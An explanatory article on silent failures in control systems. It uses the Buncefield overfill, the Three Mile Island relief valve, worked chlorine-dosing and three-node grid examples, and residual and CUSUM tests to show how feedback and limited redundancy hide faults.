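# Silent failure of autonomous control systems in power grids, chemical plants and robots

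## What does it mean for a control system to fail silently?

Automatic control systems hold physical quantities near chosen values: the voltage on a power line, the level in a tank, the position of a robot's arm. When such a system fails, an alarm often sounds or the machine stops, and people investigate. A system fails silently when it raises no error or alarm and appears to work normally while the physical state drifts out of bounds.

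A silent failure happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. On the evening of Saturday 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A screen in the control room displayed the level measured by a gauge. At 03:05 the next morning the displayed level stopped changing, although petrol kept flowing in. *Buncefield* (2011), a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards in Britain, explains why no alarm sounded. The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full. The gauging system's three alarms all used the gauge's reading, which had frozen below the levels that would trigger them. A separate switch, set higher than those alarms, should have sounded a final alarm and closed the inlet valves, but it was inoperable. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from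 the roof vents. It formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded shortly after 06:01. The explosion happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was nearly empty, and injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

### The parts of a control system

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute, describes a control loop as a sensor, a controller and an actuator connected to a physical process, such as one in a tank, a reactor or a power line. The sensor measures a property of the process, such as level or pressure, and sends the value to the controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the setpoint, and computes a command. The actuator, such as a valve, pump, breaker or motor, carries out the command and so changes the process. The sensor then measures the result and the cycle repeats,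 every few milliseconds in some loops and every few minutes in others.

In a closed loop, the system uses the result of each action to choose the next one, without a person approving it. In an open loop, fixed settings determine the output and no measurement corrects it. In manual mode, a person controls the system.

A little notation makes the weak point of the closed loop easier to see. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on faults in computer-controlled physical systems, writes the loop as three equations:

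$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$
$$y_k = h(x_k, v_k)$$
$$u_k = \pi(\hat{x}_k, r_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the true physical state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the command, $y_k$ is the measurement and $r_k$ is the target. Disturbances to the process and to the measurement are $w_k$ and $v_k$. Software computes $\hat{x}_k$, an estimate of the state, from past measurements and commands. The true state appears in the first two equations but not the third. The controller's command depends on the estimate, so if the estimate is wrong, the command will suit a state the system is not in.

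Operators also see the process through a display, which shows current and past values and lets them change setpoints. Alarms use the same data, alerting staff with a sound or a flashing line when a value crosses a limit. In practice alarms matter more than the display, since nobody can watch every value. Buncefield had a single screen for the gauging system, on which staff could fully view only one tank at a time. That night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others.

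The last part is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators and brings the plant to a safe state when a value passes a preset limit. According to NIST, this system is often independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure in them does not disable it, though some newer designs let the two communicate or put both in one device. At Buncefield, the independent high-level switch had this role.

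The same parts appear at very different scales. A grid's energy management system collects measurements from substations and power stations over a wide area, uses them to estimate the condition of the whole network, and lets control-room staff send commands back. A plant's distributed control system covers one site. Its supervisory computer sends setpoints to many local controllers, each of which holds a flow, temperature or concentration at its setpoint. A robot's control stack uses camera images and other sensor data to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it, chooses a movement, and converts it into motor commands.

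### Silent failure, crashes and false alarms

Much of the vocabulary for describing failure comes from computer science. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault causes an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's state, and a failure occurs when the error affects the delivered service. A fault can be dormant for a long time before it produces an error, and an error can be latent, meaning present but undetected.

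The failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. For example, the gauge on Tank 912 stuck, and investigators write that the cause was never properly identified. The frozen value was the gauge's failure and an input fault for the alarms. The depot as a whole failed two and a half hours later, when petrol left the tank.

Avižienis and colleagues also separate signaled failures, where a mechanism detects the loss and warns the user, from unsignaled ones. A silent failure of a control system is an unsignaled failure in which the system also keeps running and its readings look ordinary. Silence is relative to the people and devices the system is supposed to warn, so a failure can be silent even when others see it. At Buncefield, waiting tanker drivers and members of the public outside the fence saw the white vapour and alerted the staff, but the failure was silent in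 the control room, where stopping the flow began with a telephone call to another terminal.

A crash is easier to deal with than a silent failure because it is obvious. The program stops or the robot stands still, and someone investigates. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) draws this contrast for robots and formally defines silent failure for them. Because Or heads a company in this field, he has a commercial interest in the problem being taken seriously. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot has an out-of-date map that shows a clear aisle. The planning model proposes a shortcut through the aisle, and the motor controller accepts the command because the map counts as valid input. The robot keeps driving towards an obstacle that is missing from the map.

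A false alarm is the reverse of a silent failure, a warning when nothing has failed. When engineers tighten an alarm limit, they miss fewer real failures but get more false alarms, and loosening it does the opposite. A plant without any false alarms may have limits so loose that they miss real failures.

### Why "fail-silent" means something else

Readers most often confuse silent failure with "fail-silent", a design property that is usually desirable. A fail-silent component stops sending output when it is faulty, instead of sending wrong output. Avižienis and colleagues add to the confusion by using "silent failure" itself to mean that a system delivers no output at all, so the term has nearly opposite meanings in computing and in this discussion of control systems.

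If the gauge at Buncefield had been fail-silent, its reading would have vanished at 03:05, and the blank display would at least have been a reason to ask questions. Instead, the gauge kept showing its last value. Avižienis and colleagues list a stuck output among the controlled ways for a system to fail, in contrast to erratic values. Preferring a stuck output to an erratic one is sensible for many computers but looks doubtful for a tank gauge. A level that jumped about would probably have drawn attention, whereas a constant level is what a healthy gauge shows when nobody is filling the tank.

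Fail-silence helps only if something downstream detects that an expected message is missing. A high-level switch sends nothing for years because the liquid never gets that high, so a failed switch gives the same output as a working one. A component can therefore fail in the approved fail-silent way and still leave the whole system with a silent failure. This makes protective equipment awkward to supervise, because someone has to test it to learn whether it works.

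### Where the silence arises

The silence can enter at the measurement, at the alarm, or in the specification of what the system is supposed to do.

The stuck gauge is a case of wrong measurement. It had already stuck 14 times between 31 August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance, and the night of the explosion. Supervisors sometimes freed it for a time by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. Every function that depended on the gauge was wrong when its reading was wrong, so three alarms gave no more protection than one. A level instrument also gave operators misleading readings at the Texas City refinery, where a tower was overfilled, also in 2005.

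Operators can detect a wrong measurement if they have something to compare it with. Petrol was entering Tank 912, so a level reading that did not move should have looked odd. But the supervisors had no access to the flow data for this pipeline, and did not know that its flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Accounts differ on whether the gauging system could have made the comparison for them. The COMAH Competent Authority writes that later versions could raise an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed, which implies that the depot's version could not. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a function already installed there, in which operators entered the movement they intended for a tank and the system could raise an alarm if the level did something else. Operators had apparently not set it up correctly for Tank 912 that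 night. The two accounts may well describe different functions. On either account, a constant reading below the alarm levels could not trigger an alarm by itself.

With a lost alarm, the measurement is right but the warning never arrives. The alarm software may have stopped, someone may have raised the limit too far, or the link to a remote site may have broken while the screen went on showing the last value it received. NIST lists blocked information and unauthorized changes to alarm thresholds among the incidents that operators of control systems should expect. At Buncefield, anyone in the control room could alter the alarm settings, though the investigators found no indication that this played a part in the accident. A crash can also be a silent failure if it stops the program that produces the alarms, because operators normally take a quiet control room as a good sign.

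The failure of the independent switch at Buncefield could be classed as either a wrong measurement or a lost alarm. The petrol reached the switch, but the periodic tests meant to confirm that it worked could leave it disabled. The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position after a test. The installer's staff seem to have taken the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off, so after each test the lever either stayed in the position that disabled the switch or could fall into it.

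The hardest case is a wrong specification, where every component does what its designers specified but the specified behaviour is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by judging failure against the system's purpose rather than its written specification, so a service can match its specification and still fail. They add that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was one.

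Bulusu calls a closely related group "control-semantic" faults, meaning that the software's model of the machine no longer matches the actual machine, often without any bug in the code. His example is a drone that takes on a heavier load. The extra load changes how the drone responds to its motors, and if the firmware keeps the old controller settings, the drone can become unstable. Bulusu thinks such mismatches account for a large portion of real failures and often get past testing before deployment because the tests run under nominal conditions. The failure is silent until the drone starts to wobble, because every self-check still passes even though the settings are wrong for the load. In a large tank or a slow chemical process, this silent period could last much longer than in a drone.

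These categories depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Taken by themselves, the three level alarms at Buncefield worked correctly, because each compared a reading with a limit and the reading was below it. The categories are still worth keeping apart because a fix for one may not help with another. A second, independent gauge can expose a wrong measurement, but it can't restore a lost alarm or reveal that the designers chose the wrong quantity to measure.

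### Degrees of autonomy

A control system can fail silently even when it doesn't act alone. We can grade control systems by how much a person takes part. Some only recommend a setting, and an operator decides whether to make the change. Others prepare the action and wait for approval. Supervised systems act by themselves while somebody watches and can step in, and unsupervised systems act with nobody watching at the time.

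That scale describes action, which is only part of what engineers automate. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A system can leave the decision entirely to a person and still supply everything that person knows about the situation. This was nearly the case at Buncefield, where supervisors were responsible for filling the tanks but depended on one automatic system for the levels. Their authority was of little use once that information was wrong, and the same would be true for an operator who approves each proposal from a much cleverer controller.

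A system can be autonomous in this sense without being sophisticated. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reserves the word "autonomous" for systems that can form several courses of action and choose among them, and calls equipment that follows a rigid set of rules "automated". By that usage, a protective relay, which measures conditions on a piece of grid equipment and opens a breaker when they pass a limit, is automated. But NIST notes that most devices of this class have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control centre. They need it because some control tasks demand a speed and regularity that people cannot reliably provide.

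Relays, thermostats and float valves have acted without human approval for decades, mostly to everyone's benefit, so autonomy alone is not the fault. The designers of the switch on Tank 912 also intended it to shut the valves automatically, and the petrol overflowed because the switch failed to shut them.

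## How can a feedback loop hide its own fault?

At Buncefield, a stuck gauge misled the operators, so they didn't stop the flow. A wrong reading can do more harm when an automatic controller acts on it, because the controller keeps adjusting the process until the reading matches the setpoint. The reading then looks normal even though the process has moved away from the setpoint. Feedback can also hide wear in pumps and valves, because the controller compensates for lost performance by driving them harder.

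### How the controller removes an error

The usual industrial controller responds in two ways to the error, which is the setpoint minus the measurement. Proportional action changes the command in proportion to the present error. Integral action adds up the error over time, so the command keeps changing for as long as any error remains. As a formula:

$$u(t) = u_0 + K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad e(t) = r - y(t)$$

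As before, $u$ is the command, $r$ is the setpoint and $y$ is the measurement, while $u_0$ is the command's normal value. Engineers choose the gains $K_p$ and $K_i$ to set how strongly the controller reacts.

Proportional action alone usually leaves a small error, because only an error can hold the command away from its normal value. Engineers add integral action to remove this error. The integral stops changing only when the measurement equals the setpoint ($e = 0$). The controller responds in the same way whether the error comes from cold feed, a worn pump or a faulty sensor, because it receives each of them only as an error value.

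*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) points out that feedback weakens the effect of a fault and so makes the fault harder to detect. In *OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI agents that help run a simulated chemical plant, a change in feed temperature moved the controlled temperature by at most 0.16 K, and a change in steam pressure moved it by at most 0.35 K. Both times the controlled temperature then returned to its setpoint, so an operator watching only that temperature would have had little to notice.

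### An analyser that reads low

Suppose a pump adds chlorine to water flowing through a pipe at a constant rate. An analyser downstream measures the concentration, and the setpoint is 1.0 milligram per litre (mg/L). Running the pump at 50% of its full output produces this concentration. If we ignore the chlorine that reacts with impurities in the water, the concentration is proportional to the pump's output. Alarms sound if the displayed value falls below 0.6 or rises above 1.4 mg/L.

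Now the analyser develops a fault and reads only 70% of the true value. The water still contains 1.0 mg/L, but the display drops to 0.7. The controller computes an error of 0.3 and speeds up the pump. The true concentration rises, the display rises with it, and integral action keeps raising the command until the error is zero:

$$0.7\,c = 1.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{1.0}{0.7} \approx 1.43 \text{ mg/L}$$

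The display shows 1.0 again. The true concentration is above the high alarm limit, but the alarm doesn't sound because it uses the analyser's value. The only lasting sign of the fault in the control system's data is the pump command, which has risen from 50% to 71.4%, a relative increase of 43%.

Without feedback, this fault would have been harmless and visible. A pump fixed at 50% would have kept the water at 1.0 mg/L while the display showed 0.7, and somebody might have asked why. Instead, the controller raised the dose until the display read 1.0, which caused the overdose and hid the fault. Proportional action alone, with a gain of 50 percentage points of pump command per mg/L, would have settled at a display of 0.82 and a true value of 1.18, leaving a gap between the display and the setpoint that an operator could have noticed.

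A sudden fault produces a dip in the display, but slow drift produces no visible dip. Suppose the analyser loses one percentage point of sensitivity a week for 30 weeks, and the integral gain raises the command by 5 percentage points a minute for each mg/L of error. The controller raises the dose to compensate almost as fast as the drift arises, so the displayed error never exceeds about 0.00002 mg/L, which is too small for an ordinary display to show. If the analyser drifts upwards instead, the controller cuts the dose, and the water contains less disinfectant than the display shows.

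*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes the same effect in an electrolyser, a device that uses an electric current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The measured current is the true current plus a fault and random noise. Unless the control law allows for the fault, the measured current converges to the setpoint while the true current is off by the full amount of the fault.

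### A pump that wears out

Now keep the analyser accurate and let the pump weaken. If the pump has lost a fraction $L$ of its capacity, the command needed to hold 1.0 mg/L is

$$u = \frac{50\%}{1 - L}$$

When the pump has lost 20% of its capacity, the controller raises the command to 62.5% and the concentration stays on target, as the display correctly shows. At 50% lost capacity, the command reaches 100% and the concentration is still on target. The controller can't raise the command any further, so additional loss shows up as a drop in concentration. At 60% lost capacity the concentration falls to 0.8 mg/L, but the low alarm doesn't sound until the loss exceeds 70%.

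Meanwhile, the loop has used up its reserve. With a new pump, it could have handled a doubling of the water flow. At 40% lost capacity it could handle a rise of only 20%, and at 50% none at all, yet the display showed 1.0 mg/L throughout. The reserve also shrinks faster as the pump wears. Losing the first 10% of capacity raises the command by 5.6 percentage points, while going from 40% to 50% lost raises it by 16.7, so extrapolating from the early trend would overestimate the time left.

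*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a similar decline in a reactor whose contents give off heat. Deposits gradually reduce heat transfer to the cooling system, so the controller keeps opening the cooling valve further until it is fully open (saturation). Cooling alone can then no longer hold the temperature, and an operator or a supervising program has to reduce the inflow.

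Better controllers can hide faults more effectively. *Model-free control* (2013) simulates an actuator suddenly losing half its power. Its proposed controller compensates for the loss much faster than a conventional one. The faster recovery is good for the process but shortens the disturbance that might have alerted someone.

A hidden fault can also end in instability. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) describes how gradual changes in a system can go unnoticed while the controller keeps the system at equilibrium, until an imminent instability suddenly becomes apparent. For example, an analyser that reads too high makes the loop react more strongly than its designers intended, and if the reaction is strong enough, the loop oscillates. Bulusu writes that sensor drift may go unnoticed until controllers saturate or oscillate.

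### A signal that stops changing

When a signal freezes, the controller still computes commands, but the measurement no longer reflects their effects. This breaks the feedback loop, and what happens next depends on the value at which the signal froze.

If the sensor reading freezes exactly at the setpoint, the error is zero and the controller keeps the pump at 50%. The water stays at 1.0 mg/L as long as conditions stay the same. If the water flow halves overnight, the same dose of chlorine goes into half as much water. The concentration doubles to 2.0 mg/L, but the display still shows 1.0 and the pump stays at 50%.

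If the signal freezes at 0.9 mg/L, the error stays at 0.1 mg/L whatever the pump does. With the integral gain used above, the command rises by half a percentage point a minute and reaches 100% after an hour and forty minutes. By then the true concentration is 2.0 mg/L, but the display still shows 0.9. A signal frozen at 1.1 would drive the pump to zero in the same time and leave the water without chlorine. Neither value is near an alarm limit. Even at 0.99, which most operators would accept as on target, the command would reach its limit in about 17 hours.

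Repairing the analyser may not end the trouble at once, because the integral can keep growing after the pump has reached its limit. Engineers call this windup. If the signal stays frozen at 0.9 for ten hours, the computed command reaches 350%, but the pump can only deliver 100%. When the repaired analyser then reads 2.0, the controller needs another 50 minutes to remove the excess before the pump begins to slow down. *A Simulative Study on Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) notes that conventional controllers need some protection against windup. Such protection prevents the delay after the repair, but it doesn't stop a frozen signal from driving the pump to its limit.

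### The command sent and the position reached

In the pump example, the wear was visible in the command. But a command records only what the controller sent. If a valve is stuck open, the controller can send "close", and a display that shows the command will then show a closed valve.

A control room lamp misled operators about a stuck valve at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. The reactor's cooling water heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened, as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need For Change* (1979), found that the lamp showed only that the system had sent the signal to close.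 The lamp tracked the electric power that opened the valve, so when that power went off, the operators assumed the valve had shut.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a drainage line. The plant had installed the lamp as a remedy after the same valve stuck open about a year earlier.

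The temperature of the valve's drain pipe was a better signal. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close a backup valve at 130°F. But the operators testified that the pipe normally ran hot because a valve leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor had seen about 198°F in the logs. He remembered readings of around 230°F that morning and attributed them to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. The small leak had gone on for so long that the operators gave little weight to a reading above the emergency limit.

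The accident as a whole was not silent. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The lamp was only one cause of the damage to the reactor core. The operators cut back the emergency pumps because the water level in one tank was rising, which they took to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. The Commission concluded that leaving the pumps running would have prevented the damage, even with the valve open. In 1977, a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant while the reactor was at 9% power. Someone closed the backup valve about 20 minutes later, and there were no serious consequences.

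The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy. A sensor on the valve stem would have been much better, but it still wouldn't measure flow, because a valve can be open while the pipe behind it is blocked.

### Which signals betray the fault

Each of these faults leaves the main reading normal, or close to it, and shows up somewhere else.

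| Fault | Displayed concentration | Where the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser reads 30% low | At the setpoint | Pump command and chlorine consumption both rise by 43% |
| Pump weakens | At the setpoint until the command reaches 100% | Command rises while chlorine consumption stays the same |
| Signal frozen at the setpoint | At the setpoint | Reading has no noise and doesn't respond when the flow changes |
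| Signal frozen off the setpoint | Constant, slightly high or low | Command moves steadily to its limit while the reading stays still |
| Valve sticks | Depends on where it sticks | Command disagrees with measured position or flow |

The pump command alone is often not enough to identify the fault. A pump that has lost 30% of its capacity and an analyser that reads 30% low both produce a display of 1.0 mg/L and a command of 71.4%. The water is still dosed correctly with the weak pump, but the faulty analyser causes overdosing. The level in the chlorine storage tank can distinguish the two, because the plant uses more chlorine only when the analyser is at fault. A flat line can also mislead, since filtering and rounding remove noise from healthy signals too. Strip charts in an Ohio control room also froze on the day of the 2003 blackout.

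Conventional alarms don't cover these signals because alarm limits are based on what the plant has to achieve. *Process Monitoring*, a textbook chapter, starts from the need to keep process variables within specified limits for safety, product quality and profit. Chlorine concentration has such limits, but a pump command has no fixed correct value because it is meant to change with the water flow and temperature. An alarm tight enough to catch a rise from 50% to 62.5% would probably sound every busy morning, and the staff would soon switch it off.

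Much of what feedback hides doesn't need an alarm. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a research benchmark, includes a disturbance in which cooling water arrives warmer than usual. In *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018), the flow of cooling water steps up and the separator's temperature returns to normal in about ten hours. For a similar disturbance, *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) treats it as a success that its statistical test raised no alarm, because the controller had only moved a valve to a new steady position and the relation between the plant's inputs and outputs hadn't changed. Raising no alarm is reasonable for warm cooling water, but a constant offset in a sensor can also move a valve without changing that relation, so such a test might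 well miss it.

A more promising approach is to monitor both the command and the measurement. In *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control*, Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues argue for charting the controlled variables and the controller's adjustments separately, because this may clarify how a disturbance affects the process. *From Detection to Action* (2026) goes further. In a simulated reactor, it monitors actuator positions, cooling flow, rates of change and mismatches between what enters the reactor and what leaves it, and takes the normal range for each from fault-free operation. A real plant would need different ranges for different flows and seasons, a complication that a short simulation can largely avoid.

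In the 2013 study of fault-detection software, detectors found all three faults in an experiment with a model helicopter, even though a feedback controller was compensating for each one. The detectors received both the commands sent to the helicopter and its measured response, and they used residual tests, which compare a measurement with a mathematical model's prediction.

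## When can no monitor see a fault in the data it has?

The fault detectors in the helicopter experiment worked because they had a second way to calculate what each measurement should be. The gap between the measured and calculated values is called the residual, and a large one can expose a fault long before any value crosses an alarm limit. But if a healthy system could have produced the same readings, no residual test can detect the fault from them, however good the software is.

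### Predicting a measurement from the others

A residual test needs spare measurements. Suppose water flows through a pipe with a meter at each end, and both meters normally show 100 litres a second. If the outlet meter shows 90 while the inlet meter still shows 100, the residual, which is the difference between the two readings, is 10 litres a second, so a meter is wrong or the pipe leaks. With only the outlet meter, the test could not detect either fault because there would be no second reading to compare with the 90.

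Control centres apply the same idea to whole grids. Meters report power flows and voltages every few seconds, and state estimation software computes the most likely condition of the network from them. A common simplification, the DC approximation, describes that condition by one voltage angle per node. The angle measures how far the alternating voltage at a node leads or lags the voltage at a reference node, and the flow on a line depends only on the difference between the angles at its ends. In symbols,

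$$z = H\theta + \varepsilon$$

where $z$ lists the measurements, $\theta$ the unknown angles and $\varepsilon$ the measurement errors, and the matrix $H$ relates each flow to the angles. The software picks the angles $\hat\theta$ that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible. The residuals are then

$$r = z - H\hat\theta = Pz, \qquad P = I - H(H^TH)^{-1}H^T$$

*Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (2013) describes the two traditional tests. The chi-square test adds up the squared residuals and raises an alarm if the total is too large for ordinary noise. The largest-normalised-residual test looks for the faulty measurement by dividing each residual by the spread that noise alone would give it. A typical limit is 3, the value in *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022). When any measurement exceeds the limit, the procedure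 in *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) removes the one with the largest normalised residual, estimates the state again, and repeats until every remaining measurement passes.

### A grid with three nodes

The smallest useful example is a triangle of three nodes joined by three lines. Node 1 is the reference, so its angle is zero, and the angles at nodes 2 and 3 are unknown. Each line has a reactance of 1, which makes the flow on it equal to the angle difference. Meters measure the flows from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3, in that order:

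$$H = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three measurements of two unknowns allow one consistency check. The flow from 1 to 3 must equal the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3, because both routes span the same angle difference.

Suppose the true flows on lines 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, but the meter on line 1–2 reads 0.8. The readings on the two-line route add up to 1.1, while the direct line's meter reads 0.8. The estimator spreads this mismatch of 0.3 evenly, giving residuals of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. If each meter's noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, all three normalised residuals have a size of 8.7, far above the limit of 3. The test therefore detects the fault but can't locate it, because a meter on line 1–3 reading 0.3 too low, or one on line 2–3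 reading 0.3 too high, would produce the same residuals. The estimated flows are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, which are wrong on every line, including the two with accurate meters.

Sou, Sandberg and Johansson (2012), in *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks*, call a set of measurements critical if losing all of them makes it impossible to determine the state, but losing only some does not. If one measurement in a critical pair is bad, software can detect the bad data but can't identify which measurement is wrong. Any two meters in the triangle form such a pair.

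Without the meter on line 2–3, the two remaining measurements fix the two angles exactly, so each is critical by itself. If the meter on line 1–2 again reads 0.8, the software computes an angle of −0.8 at node 2 and no flow on line 2–3. Both residuals are zero, as they would be for any other error in either meter. *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* says a critical measurement has to be "blindly trusted". Losing a meter also makes the data look better, because the residuals vanish when there is nothing left to compare. Failed instruments, delayed messages and switching in the network can create critical measurements during operation, so control centres have to keep checking which parts of the state their current data can determine.

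### Errors that match a possible state

With the third meter back in place, two meters can be wrong at once and still pass the check. If the meter on line 1–2 reads 0.1 too low and the one on line 2–3 reads 0.1 too high, the joint error is (−0.1, 0, 0.1). The readings are then 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4, and every residual is zero.

The readings pass because they describe a grid that could exist. Raising the angle at node 2 by 0.1 would change the true flows by exactly the same amounts:

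$$H\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 \\ 0 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the real grid, 0.5 flows into node 2 and 0.3 continues to node 3, so the customers at node 2 use 0.2. The readings show them using nothing, which is unusual but possible. If line 1–2 can safely carry only 0.45, it is overloaded while operators see a reading of 0.4, which is within the limit.

A single fault can cause matching errors in two meters that share electronics. Suppose both meters are in the substation at node 2 and count power leaving the node as positive. The true values there are −0.5 and 0.3, and the meters show −0.4 and 0.4. An offset of 0.1 in the shared electronics would produce both errors. *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* calls simultaneous bad readings naturally rare, which is fair if the meters fail independently.

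In a grid of any size, an error of the form $Hc$, where $c$ is any change of state, leaves the residuals unchanged and shifts the estimated state by $c$. People can also falsify data, but none of these examples requires it.

Adding another meter helps only partly. Suppose engineers also measure the power that node 2 takes from the grid. The largest normalised residual then correctly identifies the single error of 0.3 on line 1–2. The test also detects the joint error, but the largest normalised residual now belongs to the new meter, which is correct. The standard procedure would discard that meter, find that the other three measurements agree perfectly, and report that node 2 uses no power. An error of 0.2 in the new meter alone would have left the same four residuals, and the procedure selects an explanation with one faulty meter over one with two.

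Information from outside the meters can break such ties. Operators can feed a load forecast into the estimator as a "pseudo-measurement" with a wide allowance for error. A forecast that node 2 will use about 0.2 makes an estimate of zero suspicious, but only if the forecast's error is usually much smaller than 0.2. The forecast would also count against a correct estimate on a day when the customers use nothing.

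The equations can be wrong too. Zhu and Abur note in *Identification of Network Parameter Errors* (2006) that estimators normally assume the stored network properties are correct. If line 2–3 really had a reactance of 2, three perfect meters would disagree with the model, and the software might discard a good measurement. An estimator can also fail to produce any result, as a regional one did before the 2003 blackout.

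Robots face a similar limit. Engineers can compare the outputs of the modules in a robot's perception software much as they compare meter readings. According to *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), the number of simultaneous faults that such comparisons can correctly identify is an intrinsic property of the system, set by its redundancy. A robot can sometimes obtain more information by moving. In a simulation-style scenario in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025), a space robot turns so that a damaged sensor, a moving scene and poor viewing conditions would each produce a different test result.

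### How long a slow drift stays hidden

A fault that does leave a residual can still stay hidden for days if it grows slowly. Suppose a chlorine analyser drifts by 0.002 mg/L per hour, and a monitor compares its reading every hour with an accurate reference. An alarm sounds when the difference exceeds 0.15 mg/L. The drift takes 75 hours to reach that threshold.

The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of lowering the threshold, assuming the hourly difference has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 mg/L.

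| Threshold (mg/L) | Time for the drift alone to reach it | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 75 hours | 15 days |
| 0.10 | 50 hours | 22 hours |
| 0.05 | 25 hours | 3 hours |

Few operators would tolerate a false alarm every day, let alone every three hours. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, offers a better bargain because it uses past readings as well as the latest one. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives the usual form. Let $y_i$ be the difference at reading $i$ divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The test keeps a running total:

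$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + y_i - k)$$

The allowance $k$, usually half the shift that engineers want to detect, keeps returning the total $C_i$ to zero while the differences are only noise. A persistent offset larger than $k$ makes the total climb, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds a limit $h$. A second, mirror-image total is used to detect drift in the other direction.

The chapter compares the CUSUM test, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, to a simple threshold at three standard deviations. CUSUM detects a sudden shift of one standard deviation after about 10 readings on average, while the threshold takes 44. CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, one every 465 readings instead of one every 370. The threshold detects a large shift of three standard deviations slightly faster, in 2.0 readings instead of 2.6, so plants often run both tests together.

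Without noise, the same CUSUM settings would raise the alarm for the drifting analyser after 28 hours, when its reading would be off by 0.056 mg/L. The simple threshold would take 75 hours. Noise usually makes both alarms go off earlier, and it speeds up the simple threshold more.

Even the best test has to trade delay against false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give an approximation for the average delay when false alarms are rare:

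$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{|\ln \alpha|}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\delta^2}{2} \text{ for a shift of } \delta \text{ standard deviations}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of false alarms per reading, and $D$ measures how different the readings look after the change. Halving the shift quadruples the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 5 readings to the delay if the shift is one standard deviation, and about 460 if it is a tenth of a standard deviation.

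In their simulated example, the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 samples, which is too small a change to see in a plot of the data. A CUSUM limit of 2 on their version of the running total detects the change 60 samples later, while a limit of 1 gives a false alarm at sample 112. The 60-sample delay comes from a single run and is probably shorter than usual. Their approximation gives a delay of 400 samples, although it overstates the delay for a limit this low. A delay of 60 samples lasts one second at 60 readings a second and two months with daily readings.

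### Why the reference must come from outside the loop

The 28-hour figure depends on having an accurate reference. Without one, an engineer might run CUSUM on the difference between the analyser's reading and the setpoint. But integral action keeps that difference close to zero, as the earlier chlorine example showed, so the CUSUM total never climbs, however long the drift continues. A more sophisticated test won't help either, because the controller has already removed the signal.

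The comparison therefore needs a value that the loop doesn't force to agree, such as a laboratory sample, a second analyser's reading or the amount of chlorine the plant uses. How often that value arrives matters as much as the choice of test. With one laboratory sample a day and the same noise as before, CUSUM and the simple threshold would both raise an alarm on the fourth day.

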